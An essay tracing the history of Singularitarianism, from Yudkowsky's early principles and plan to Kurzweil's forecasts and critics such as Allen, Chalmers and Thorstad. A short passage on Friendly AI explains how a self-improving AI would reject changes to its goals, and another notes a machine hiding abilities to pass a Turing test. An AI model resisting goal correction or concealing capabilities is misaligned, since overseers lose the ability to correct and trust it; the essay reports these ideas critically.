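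The first definitional principle, Singularity, requires only that a Singularitarian have some picture of the singularity. It could be an economic boom that ends poverty or a planet whose matter has all been turned into computers. Yudkowsky thought people with either picture should divide their efforts in about the same way. That seems too generous, because a person who expects only a boom has much less reason to worry about what goals the machines will have. Yudkowsky was more interested in how imagining the singularity changes people. Those who try to imagine a mind more rational than their own may start to correct their own thinking.

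Activism is the principle that excludes spectators. Yudkowsky changed the meaning of both halves of Plus's word, from someone who believes in the idea of the Singularity to someone who works for the event itself. He roughly rated commitment at 25% for helping when a chance comes up, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them. He admitted that for many members activism might consist of waiting for something to do, but said they must at least be willing. In practice, a willing person with nothing to do is hard to tell from a spectator.

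Under Ultratechnology, the singularity had to be a natural event that people brought about with technology. Yudkowsky wrote, "If you do something by pressing a button, it's technology," whereas doing it by chanting a spell is magic. A better personal philosophy didn't count as greater-than-human intelligence, because the improvement had to involve hardware. Religious people could join as long as they kept their beliefs out of the engineering, but ideally they would mention those beliefs at most once. Yudkowsky wanted to be strict about this because he expected plenty of "loonies" once the group went public.

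Globalism excludes anyone who wants a singularity only for herself. Yudkowsky gave the example of a woman who thinks the first person to copy her mind into a computer will control everything, and who wants to be that person. He would call her a posthumanist. He compared "Singularitarian" to "libertarian", which describes someone who wants liberty for a whole society, for whatever reason. The principle does not require altruism. A Singularitarian may want to become a god if she believes that everyone else can too. She may even expect the singularity to exterminate humanity, as long as she expects to die with everyone else. The principle gives other people no say in whether to take that risk.

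### Five principles that describe one

Apotheosis is the hope that every human being's mind and lifespan can grow without end. Yudkowsky accepted that such growth might be impossible. He noted that 150,000 people die every day and said he was working to permanently end these deaths, along with poverty, cruelty and every other evil.

Solidarity contains the main argument for building a superintelligence quickly. Yudkowsky argued that someone will sooner or later create either a superintelligence or a superweapon, and that people can only choose which comes first. He thought the most likely superweapon was nanotechnology, machines that build things at the scale of atoms. He wanted the superintelligence to come first because it could at least have a conscience. He also argued that delay would mean many people alive at the time would die of old age, and that enforcing it would drive the work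 into secrecy, probably among rogue states or terrorists.

He even thought all of humanity might share the goal of creating a superintelligence if people knew it would kill everyone, because dying while creating something better is less pointless than dying in a nanotechnological war. Most people would probably disagree. The more ordinary version of the argument also depends heavily on the superintelligence having a conscience. If it could be as indifferent to people as a weapon is, building it first would not protect them.

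The principle of Intelligence calls for respect for intelligence, including human intelligence. People in every earlier age lacked arguments that someone later invented, and Yudkowsky inferred that he must lack some too. His ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian was that greater minds might find them. He also saw the principle as a safeguard against fanaticism, since a Singularitarian should be willing to call an idea stupid even when it serves the cause.

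Independence means treating the singularity as a personal goal that needs nobody's permission. A Singularitarian would carry on even if all the others died. A donor who gives a colleague a million dollars for a project is therefore not a patron, and the colleague owes no gratitude, because each is using the other to reach a shared goal. Spectators would lack Independence as well as Activism, but Independence is only descriptive, so someone without it can still be called a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky warned that it might reflect his own philosophy more than the group's.

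Nonsuppression means not trying to stop other people's technologies, even dangerous ones. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a short war across the whole planet, and he still opposed banning or regulating its development. He gave several reasons:

- For every person who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, there is probably another who feels the reverse, and both lose if they fight.
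- A ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists.
- Fear of technology spreads, so a law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for one against AI.
- He could not be sure that he knew better than the people developing the technology, or that AI would not turn out to need it.

The argument about rogue states resembles Vinge's argument from competition, and both leave out agreements that governments could check. Yudkowsky did favour stopping the spread of dangerous technologies, as with nuclear weapons, and he allowed Singularitarians to oppose any project that deliberately moved against theirs.

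### A plan to finish by 2010

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed reaching the singularity through a *seed AI*, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and overtakes people by recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005. These dates were his estimate of how soon people would have to build the AI to reach the singularity before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity, rather than a forecast of when AI was most likely to arrive.

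Yudkowsky thought no single project could afford to build a mind, so he wanted to spread the work:

1. Volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone can read and improve.
2. The first products would be modest tools to help programmers find errors and write software more cheaply.
3. Companies would build an industry on these tools, as they had on the free operating system Linux, and would pay for many of the improvements.
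4. A smaller team would use the results to create the seed AI and run the final version, the "Last Program", on rented supercomputers.

Yudkowsky's best existing example of a seed AI was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done original work in game-playing and chip design. Programming tools did become a large business for AI companies, but about two decades later and by different methods. Nanotechnological war had not happened by 2010 and still has not. The deadline, which was a large part of the reason for hurrying, therefore depended on a danger whose timing, at least, Yudkowsky got badly wrong.

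### Whom to tell, and when

The preface to the Principles describes a time a few years before the singularity, when every personal computer has its own AI and programmers openly discuss how to start it. Yudkowsky expected "a madhouse" if the singularity then happened in public and took more than a few milliseconds, with everyone who took it seriously trying anything to influence it. He called "future panic" the single greatest danger to all of them.

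In the Plan he dealt with this mainly by choosing the audience. He wanted to give the full idea to programmers and Internet tycoons. Other technology enthusiasts, such as science-fiction fans and readers of *Wired*, would get a version that encouraged them to feel the singularity was theirs. In the easiest scenario, politicians would not interfere, television would not cover the subject, and the people most hostile to technology would be "worrying about something else". Some supercomputer suppliers might have to turn a blind eye when the time came.

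Yudkowsky doubted that this would work, because it would fail as soon as the idea reached a wider audience, and he expected someone else to spread it if the Singularitarians did not. Since everyone would find out eventually, he considered the ethical question of whether it was right to leave "the average guy" out of humanity's victory more or less moot. But people who find out only at the end have little chance to influence what happens, so the question remains.

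He also expected government opposition and wanted to be ready to fight AI regulation, or to evade it if it passed. Some laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He had already dropped a plan to run the Last Program across the Internet, partly because such a public effort would be an easy target.

To judge how much of the story a listener could bear, Yudkowsky used a scale of "future shock levels" that he had published in 1999. It runs from 0 to 4:

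| Level | What no longer shocks a person | Typical group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | The average person |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Readers of technology magazines |
| 2 | A medical end to ageing, major genetic engineering | Science-fiction fans |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, copying minds into computers | Extropians and other transhumanists |
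| 4 | The singularity | Singularitarians |

Yudkowsky advised going no more than about one level above the listener. Someone still uneasy about virtual reality may be willing to hear about a cure for ageing, but talk of uploading minds will probably frighten her even if she believes it. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, suggested in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* that readers could find their own level by noticing that lower levels seem boring and higher ones look flaky. It added that careful wording can move people up the scale.

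People soon began using the levels to describe what fascinated them. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant to measure what people could accept calmly. By that standard, he joked, New Agers were at about level −3, because pyramids still impressed them. The rule of one level at a time is plausible advice for a conversation, but it seems to come from his own experience rather than measurements. On this scale, a lack of alarm also counts as a kind of progress, although a person may be alarmed because she understands the risk.

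Gordon Worley edited the *Singularitarian FAQ*, which probably dates from about 2001. He wrote that Singularitarians were not interested in spreading their ideas to everyone, only in finding people who could help. He did not count people as Singularitarians if they merely thought the singularity would occur. He reported that Singularitarians expected it by around 2030, and that most thought that if it had not happened by then, some disaster had probably prevented it. He told scared readers that they might just have mild future shock, which should pass. He asked those with real objections not to block the work and to help make the technologies safer. He said they could then carry on living much as before while others moved on.

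### The Singularity Institute and the quarrel over the name

The Plan called for a nonprofit organisation, and in July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Yudkowsky had imagined it starting with one or two full-time developers, growing to a couple of dozen people, and relying mainly on donations from Silicon Valley millionaires.

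The Institute made much of the Plan obsolete within a few months. In a note at the top of the document, Yudkowsky explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. A small private research team would therefore build it instead of an open collaboration, possibly without an AI industry and with no plan at the time to make it open source.

That September the members argued about what to call themselves. John Smart, a teacher who ran the website Singularity Watch, had asked for a formal vote between "Singularitarians" and "Singularians". On the Extropians' list, John Grigg jokingly suggested "Eliezerarians". "This is not a cult," Yudkowsky replied, and told Grigg to wash his mouth out with soap. He said he had no authority over any other Singularitarian, and recommended the principle of Independence.

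The writer Damien Broderick thought that if priority counted, the Singularitarians should be called "Vernans", after Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky answered that the singularity was not about the people who invented or promoted the idea, and that if he turned out to be wrong they should throw him out "with last week's dishwater". J. R. Molloy proposed "Singulariters". Broderick also asked why they needed a name at all. He argued that people who try to build superintelligent machines are AI engineers or cognitive scientists, even if they suspect their work will lead to a singularity.

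The artist Natasha Vita-More asked whether the Institute meant to study the coming singularity and ways of dealing with it, or to "exercise a belief system". She worried that making the singularity a belief system would narrow an enormous field of study. "Neither," Yudkowsky answered. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He said the Institute's analysis had shown this to be significantly more promising than any other course, and that time was valuable.

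Brian Atkins, writing as the Institute's director, added that Smart was taking care of the "other stuff", such as research, conferences and spreading the idea. Smart's approach was quite different from Yudkowsky's. On his website, which Molloy copied to the list, Smart wrote that a "Singularity Watcher" need not be convinced that the singularity would happen, or be happy about it, but did not want to be caught off guard by its social effects. He wanted to educate the public, and offered a reading list, mailing lists for events and news, and confident investment advice.

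The term "Singularitarian" remained in use after the quarrel, but Plus's original meaning, a person with a view about the future, described Smart's watchers better than it described the people at the Institute.

### From speed to safety

Yudkowsky had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", as he put it in the Principles. He reasoned roughly that a greater mind would understand more, including what is right, and would act on what it knew. Its designers did not need to give it good values, because it would find better ones than theirs, and the best thing they could do was to finish building it quickly. On this view, if it decided that human beings should not survive, it would presumably be correct, and people would agree if they were clever enough to follow the argument.

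By the revision of April 2001 he had found two weak points in this. The first was the meaning of "ethical". He still thought that a superintelligence would probably be extremely ethical, but he no longer claimed to know that this meant kindness or love as people understand them. The second was that there might be no objective morality, in which case a mind could not find the right values by thinking harder, and its goals would have to come from somewhere else. He wrote that he would then choose Apotheosis, endless growth for everyone.

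The two doubts had practical consequences. If a machine's goals do not come from its intelligence, they come from the way people build it, whether or not the builders have thought about them. This is the reasoning behind *Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence that people design to benefit humans and to keep doing so as it changes itself. He set out the idea in 2001 in *Creating Friendly AI*, a text of about 280 pages. *Creating Friendly AI* included praise from Drexler and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

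Much of the argument is about the mistake of picturing an AI as a kind of person. Human beings evolved to be kind in some situations and ruthless in others. A machine has no such history, so there is no reason to expect it to resent its makers, seek revenge or love them. The frightening robots in films and the benevolent superintelligence in Yudkowsky's own earlier thinking both depended on this mistake.

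Friendly goals would also have to survive self-improvement. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would judge each proposed change to itself by its existing goals. An AI whose goal is to benefit people would therefore have a reason to reject any change that would remove that goal. The same reasoning applies to a bad goal, so the builders would have to get the goals largely right before self-improvement began. He knew that they would make errors, so he wanted an AI that treated its goals as an imperfect description of what its programmers meant and let them correct it. This was mostly a theory of how such an AI ought to work, and it did not settle whether anyone could build one.

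At first he wanted the singularity to be safe as well as fast. The revised Principles still include the claim that humanity's best chance is to create the singularity as fast as possible. Worley likewise wanted it as soon and as safely as possible. He thought the chance of disaster was high at the time but would fall, because the research that brought the singularity nearer would also make it safer. That holds only if the same people work on intelligence and safety at a similar pace. A project that worked on intelligence alone would bring the singularity nearer and make it more dangerous.

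Worley also considered how a dumb AI might fail. If told to love its creator, it might turn the universe into copies of him. Worley thought this kind of error was easy to prevent and worried more about an evil AI that would take everything for itself. Later writers on AI safety, including Yudkowsky, mostly came to think that malice was unlikely and that a badly specified goal was very hard to avoid.

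The Institute kept working on how to build a mind. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) divided general intelligence into five levels, from code up to deliberation. But over the next couple of years Yudkowsky became much more pessimistic about his earlier plans. In autobiographical essays from 2008 he wrote that he had been lucky to lack the ability to carry them out, since success could have destroyed the world. The argument for racing had depended on the idea that a superintelligence was safer to create than a weapon. Once he gave up that idea, finishing first was useful only to someone who had already solved the problem of the machine's goals.

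In 2004 he proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as an answer to what those goals should be. The AI would try to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and would act where those wishes agreed, rather than follow values written down by its programmers. This gave the public a part in the singularity that the Plan had not, although the AI would decide what people wanted.

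## Kurzweil, the Singularity Summits and the critics, 2001 to 2013

While Yudkowsky was losing faith in his early plans, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was bringing the singularity to a much larger public. Kurzweil was known for a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people, which he was demonstrating by 1976, according to the NZ Herald. Whereas Yudkowsky had proposed a project that a small group might finish, Kurzweil used a set of graphs to argue that current trends would bring everyone to the singularity by about 2045. His critics mostly questioned whether the trends would last and whether cheaper computing would produce intelligence.

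### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that the pace of change is rising, but that most forecasters assume it will stay at the rate they have recently experienced. He estimated that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

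That figure seems to apply each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000. A more serious problem is that a year of progress has no standard measure. Kurzweil counted "paradigm shifts", or changes of basic approach, but which changes count as basic is a matter of judgment.

His explanation for the acceleration has two feedback loops. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and as computers become better value, people spend more on them. He put this into a small model with three assumptions:

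1. The computing power that a fixed sum buys is proportional to what people know about building computers.
2. That knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the amount of computing in use.
3. Spending on computers grows exponentially.

With constant spending, the first two assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. The third makes the growth double exponential, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. The simplified formula at the end of Kurzweil's derivation is wrong, because its exponent rises only with the square of time. But his assumptions do lead to a double exponential, and the curve he fitted to his data is also a double exponential.

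Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

The trend had continued through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Moore's law applies only to the last. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over.

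### From cheap computing to 2029 and 2045

To turn the curve into a date for AI, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, even a hundredfold error in the brain estimate would shift the date by less than seven years.

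Kurzweil thought machines would need more than powerful hardware to match human intelligence, and he expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain. In a Q&A about his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he said that the resolution of brain scans was doubling roughly every year and that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen brain regions. He considered it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He predicted that engineers would add the brain's methods to their existing techniques and that machines would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. His usual date for this is 2029.

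He thought such machines would quickly overtake people, partly because they could copy what they learned. His team had spent years training one research computer to recognise continuous speech, and anyone could then download the result in seconds. He also expected machines to redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles. He predicted that tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect human brains to computers, so that by the 2030s most human thinking would be nonbiological.

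Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045 because the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains together, and the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* questions why the threshold should be a billion, and why the changes Kurzweil predicted for the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. This criticism seems right. His curve is smooth, so it can show when a number becomes very large, but not how large it must be for civilisation to break with its past. The calculation also treats computing power as intelligence, as Yudkowsky's early sketch had done before Hanson objected.

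### What he kept and changed in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates and wrote that humanity was on schedule. But by his own figures, computing had fallen behind his earlier forecasts. In 2023 a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is about thirteen and a half doublings, or one every sixteen months, the doubling time he now gives. Yearly doubling would have multiplied computing power per dollar by more than 260,000 over the same period, and his curve from 2001 implied a factor of about 220,000.

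An 11,200-fold improvement is still extraordinary, but the later dates depended on the doubling time continuing to shrink, and it had not. Computing power per dollar has to double about every nine months to get from one brain in 2023 to ten billion brains in 2049. At sixteen months per doubling, the same increase takes 44 years, which moves the 2049 date to the late 2060s.

Kurzweil's description of 2045 changed too. He now emphasised that people would connect the outer layers of their brains to computers in the cloud, extending their own minds by a factor of millions. If everyone did this, total human intelligence would be millions of times its present level, well short of a billion times. He also now expected nanotechnology to mature during the 2030s rather than the 2020s.

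The biggest change was in Kurzweil's account of how AI would arrive. In 2024 he attributed recent breakthroughs to deep learning, in which large artificial neural networks learn from examples. These networks are loosely inspired by the brain, but engineers did not build them by copying it region by region. In October 2024 neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, so an effective model of the whole human brain was still far away.

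Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 therefore looks much better than the route he gave for reaching it. He first made the forecast in 1999, and he notes that a 2018 survey of AI experts still gave a combined estimate of around 2060. His test is whether a machine can pass for a human in a text conversation, under strict rules that he agreed on in a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He points out that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because instantly solving any mathematical problem would reveal that it was not human.

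### A Singularitarian as someone who has reflected

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined a Singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life". He titled one chapter "Ich bin ein Singularitarian".

Kurzweil's definition of a Singularitarian includes people who have understood the singularity and reflected on it but do nothing about it, whereas Yudkowsky's requires action. A reader could meet Kurzweil's definition by finishing the book and taking it seriously. His definition apparently also includes someone who has thought carefully about the singularity and wants to prevent it.

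The two definitions suit different views of the future. If the outcome depends on who builds the first superintelligence and how, people who merely understand this are not much help. If broad trends are bringing the singularity anyway, individuals mainly have to prepare for it, for instance by staying healthy long enough to benefit. Kurzweil also said society should give higher priority to defences against dangerous new technologies, and he proposed a large project for responding to engineered viruses, but he did not make such work part of his definition.

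### The Summits, a university and a magazine cover

The two camps both spoke at the Singularity Summits, which the Singularity Institute held every year from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded them, with help from a Stanford University programme that hosted the first. The speakers in 2006 included Nick Bostrom, Eric Drexler and Max More, all from the old Extropian circle, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who were both critical of Kurzweil's vision. Later Summits alternated between the San Francisco area and New York. Vernor Vinge spoke in 2008, David Chalmers in 2009, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in 2012.

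For many people in the audience, Kurzweil was the attraction. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) wrote that he was the most revered speaker, closed the first day in New York, and was the only one to overrun, by twenty minutes. The reporter thought the crowd was rapt, though not because they especially wanted to know what he had to say. Forbes (2009) described robotic-car builders, computer engineers and anti-ageing scientists among the speakers trying to win a wider audience and persuade venture capitalists "to open their wallets".

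Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2009 at a NASA research site in California, with Google among its backers. It awarded no degrees. About forty students attended the first summer programme, which lasted nine weeks and cost $25,000. They studied fast-moving technologies and planned ventures that could help a billion people within ten years. The organisation also ran short courses for executives. Its teaching focused on using accelerating technology and dealt little, if at all, with controlling the goals of a superintelligence.

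In February 2011, *Time* put the singularity on its cover with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Kurzweil had been slightly more cautious in 2005, when he wrote that people would be able to live as long as they wanted, but that this was not the same as living forever. Lev Grossman, who wrote the *Time* article, took the singularity seriously but doubted parts of the idea. He introduced it to millions of readers who had never heard of the Institute or its mailing lists.

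### Whether the curve will bend

Exponential growth usually levels off, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, and the graph then looks like a stretched S. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose work on historical milestones Kurzweil had used in his book, accused Kurzweil of mistaking the lower part of an S-curve for an exponential. Hofstadter made a similar objection.

The two curves are very hard to tell apart early on. Suppose one quantity grows exponentially from 1, and another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. When the first reaches 10, the second is at 9.9, and when the first reaches 100, the second is at 91. The difference becomes dramatic only as the first reaches 1,000, when the second is at 500. With noisy data, an observer could easily miss the bend until growth was already slowing.

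Kurzweil had answered this in 2001. He agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that when one approaches its limit, people switch to another, and the chain of S-curves forms a continuing exponential. This had already happened at least four times in computing. He accepted that matter and energy set a final limit, but calculated that civilisation would not come near it this century.

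Four successful handovers are reasonable evidence that there will be a fifth, but they don't show that a replacement must always be ready or that it will be as good. He expected nanotubes to replace silicon, but they did not, and much of the recent gain has come from running many calculations in parallel on chips designed for the purpose. This supports his view that engineers find ways round obstacles, but it also suggests that nobody can know in advance how fast the next solution will be.

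Modis also objected to the "knee of the curve", the point where Kurzweil said exponential growth turns explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, because its doubling time never changes. Where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 he wrote that the world had entered the sharply steepening part of the curve in the early 2020s. An observer at almost any time could say the same, because recent change always looks steep compared with what came before.

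The technology writer Kevin Kelly had made much the same complaint in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replied that his metaphor was a black hole's event horizon, where densities are large but not infinite, rather than a point of infinity. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks he predicted infinite growth, but it does not answer Kelly, because an exponential curve has no special place for a horizon either.

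### Processing power and the complexity brake

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the singularity, in which the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that he saw no reason at all to believe in one. He said that being able to imagine a future does not make it likely, and gave domed cities and jet-pack commuting as examples. He added that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust" that solves every problem. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, told the magazine that he was also a sceptic.

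Pinker's first point is weak against Kurzweil, who argued from measured trends. The second is stronger, but Kurzweil had already agreed that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. Their real disagreement was about how quickly the software would come, and Kurzweil had no data on progress in understanding minds comparable to his century of data on computing prices.

Others thought the programme was possible but less urgent than its supporters believed. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that people might have superintelligent AI and uploaded brains in a century. But he thought this was less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and did not think it justified neglecting war, poverty, disease or climate change.

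In October 2011, Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made the most detailed attack on the software side. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and paid for a large brain-research institute. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* notes that their article appeared in *MIT Technology Review* just before that year's Summit in New York. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument. They held that human-level AI needs software, which people can get by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

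Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". The more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so the brain gets harder to understand as they learn more. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes the passage beside one by Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected each discovery to speed up the next, while Allen and Greaves expected each to reveal more work. According to Innovation Toronto, Allen later compared understanding the brain to a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine.

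In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) began by complaining that Allen did not seem to have read his book. His main argument was that the human genome holds too little information to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections separately. It contains about 800 million bytes, or perhaps 50 million once the repetition is compressed, and only part of that describes the brain. The connections must therefore come from a much smaller set of patterns repeated many times, and scientists only have to understand the patterns.

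The genome's size limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be, but it does not show how long it will take to understand the brain. A short set of instructions may still be very hard to understand, and mathematicians know many tiny programs whose behaviour nobody can predict without running them. The genome also works inside a cell that interprets it, and the brain then takes years of experience to develop.

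Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, offered a different reply, arguing that people who can scan a brain and simulate it need not understand how it works. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this, arguing that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. A brain scan might similarly leave out information that a simulation needs.

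Allen and Greaves seem to have been largely right about the brain, but the complexity brake slowed AI much less than it slowed neuroscience. AI advanced mostly by the third route, building from scratch, which did not depend on the detailed understanding they thought necessary. Engineers trained neural networks on huge amounts of text and images and obtained abilities they could not fully explain. Allen and Greaves had expected AI programs to remain narrow and brittle, and Kurzweil had expected the brain to supply the missing methods.

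### Chalmers's argument without the curves

Chalmers tried to state the case for a singularity without relying on Kurzweil's curves or his dates. He used AI for machines of at least human-level intelligence, AI+ for machines more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for superintelligence. The argument in his 2010 paper has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unless a "defeater" gets in the way, people will build AI before long.
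2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after, with the same exception.
4. So AI++ will arrive fairly soon unless a defeater prevents it.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers mentions disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention as examples. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so an objection to Kurzweil's date, such as Allen's, mostly doesn't affect Chalmers's argument.

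Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. And unguided evolution produced human intelligence, so intelligent designers should eventually be able to produce it too. Someone who thinks a mind requires more than a machine will reject the first reason. But the premise looks fairly safe over a span of centuries, and more so given recent progress.

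The second premise depends on how people build AI. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an *extendible* method, one they can improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since having another child does not produce a cleverer kind of mind. Copying a brain might not be extendible either. Training a neural network seems extendible, because engineers can use more data, more computing power and better training methods.

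Chalmers's argument depends mostly on the third premise, which relies on Good's claim that a machine better than its designers could design a better one still. The process reaches superintelligence only if the gains do not shrink too fast. Chalmers therefore assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers a case where this fails, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then keep increasing, but by no more than about 21% in total.

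Chalmers thinks this case unlikely. He suggests that Alan Turing was not enormously more intelligent than an average person, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person did not. The example shows that a small difference in ability can matter a great deal. But Turing was working in a new field, where there was a lot to find. The argument works only if small differences still matter at the fiftieth generation, after machines have made the easier discoveries.

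In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer and technologist Ramez Naam considered a pessimistic case in which the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one about 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19%, and the whole series of gains would only double the first AI's intelligence.

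Naam's ceiling depends on more than the square law. His numbers fit a case in which every generation designs its successor from scratch and has the same amount of time to do it. If each generation instead builds on the previous one's work, the effort accumulates, and intelligence keeps rising by the same amount each year, with no explosion and no ceiling.

### Thorstad on ideas that get harder to find

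The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argued that Chalmers had given far too little evidence for growth sustained over so many steps. His most important reason was that research tends to get harder as it advances, because people find the easy ideas first. His main example, from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, was that the chip industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years.

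So Moore's law, which Kurzweil treated as evidence that progress feeds on itself, held only because people put much more effort into it. This is a strong objection to reading the curve as a law of nature, but it less clearly rules out an intelligence explosion. Chip density doubled about twenty times in the period, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort was enough for nearly five doublings of chip density. If machines did the research, and better chips meant proportionately more machine researchers, the effort would grow faster than the difficulty and progress would speed up.

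In Kurzweil's model, difficulty rises faster than in these figures. Each doubling of computing power takes twice as much computing effort as the last, while the research needed for each doubling in the chip data rose by only about 14%.

But the conditions for such a speed-up are demanding. More transistors do not automatically provide more or better researchers, and Thorstad gives other reasons the loop might weaken. A project can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, which may be an experiment or a factory. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms, and larger systems need more energy and money.

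He also argues that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in performance. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady gains in rating. How disappointing this is depends on the scale. Chess ratings are designed so that each extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so the same progress looks steady in points and exponential in odds. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence that we could use to decide which description is right.

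Thorstad seems to have shown that the third premise needs much more support than Chalmers gave it, but not that it is false. The outcome depends on how quickly research gets harder compared with how quickly machines add to the research, and neither a curve of computing prices nor a comparison with Turing measures that.

### The Institute gives up the name

By 2012 the Singularity Institute was moving away from outreach and wanted to concentrate on the mathematics of safe AI. It had already handed its courses on clear thinking to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Pinker, who had dismissed the singularity in 2008, spoke about the decline of violence at the October 2012 Summit, which suggests that the event had broadened.

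In December 2012 the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped to found. As part of the deal, the Institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations, and on 30 January 2013 it announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The new name also described its work better. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, and his colleagues had already begun to prefer the term "intelligence explosion" for the event that concerned them, because "singularity" had acquired so many meanings.

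## The earlier events said to have been singularities

Kurzweil and his critics argued mostly about where current trends lead. Other writers have looked for singularities in the past, and have proposed fire, speech, farming, writing, printing and the industrial revolution. If civilisation has crossed a threshold like this before, it can presumably do so again, and people might learn from how it went. But these writers draw very different lessons from the events they cite.

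### Who cites which events

Vinge and Kurzweil cited past events to argue that such thresholds are real. Vinge compared the change he expected with the rise of humans, and Kurzweil charted milestones from the first living things to the personal computer.

*Looking at technological singularities in our past & future*, on the Fabius Maximus website, names fire, farming and writing as past singularities because each radically changed the world. *Prepare for the next singularity. It will change everything*, on the same site, adds the industrial revolution. Fabius Maximus points out that humanity has survived ice ages, natural disasters and its own follies, and concludes that we should look to the future "with anticipation, not fear", while preparing for the obvious risks. He thinks the next singularity might come from space travel, genetic engineering, fusion power or longer lives as well as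 from AI, so a singularity in his sense doesn't require an intelligence greater than ours.

Kevin Kelly cited past singularities to make the idea less dramatic. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he called language "a singularity of sorts" and said the same of writing, but argued that the people who acquired them noticed nothing unusual. He imagined a caveman at a campfire 100,000 years ago announcing to his friends that they were all talking. His point was that nobody could have said this, because people recognize such a change only after it is complete.

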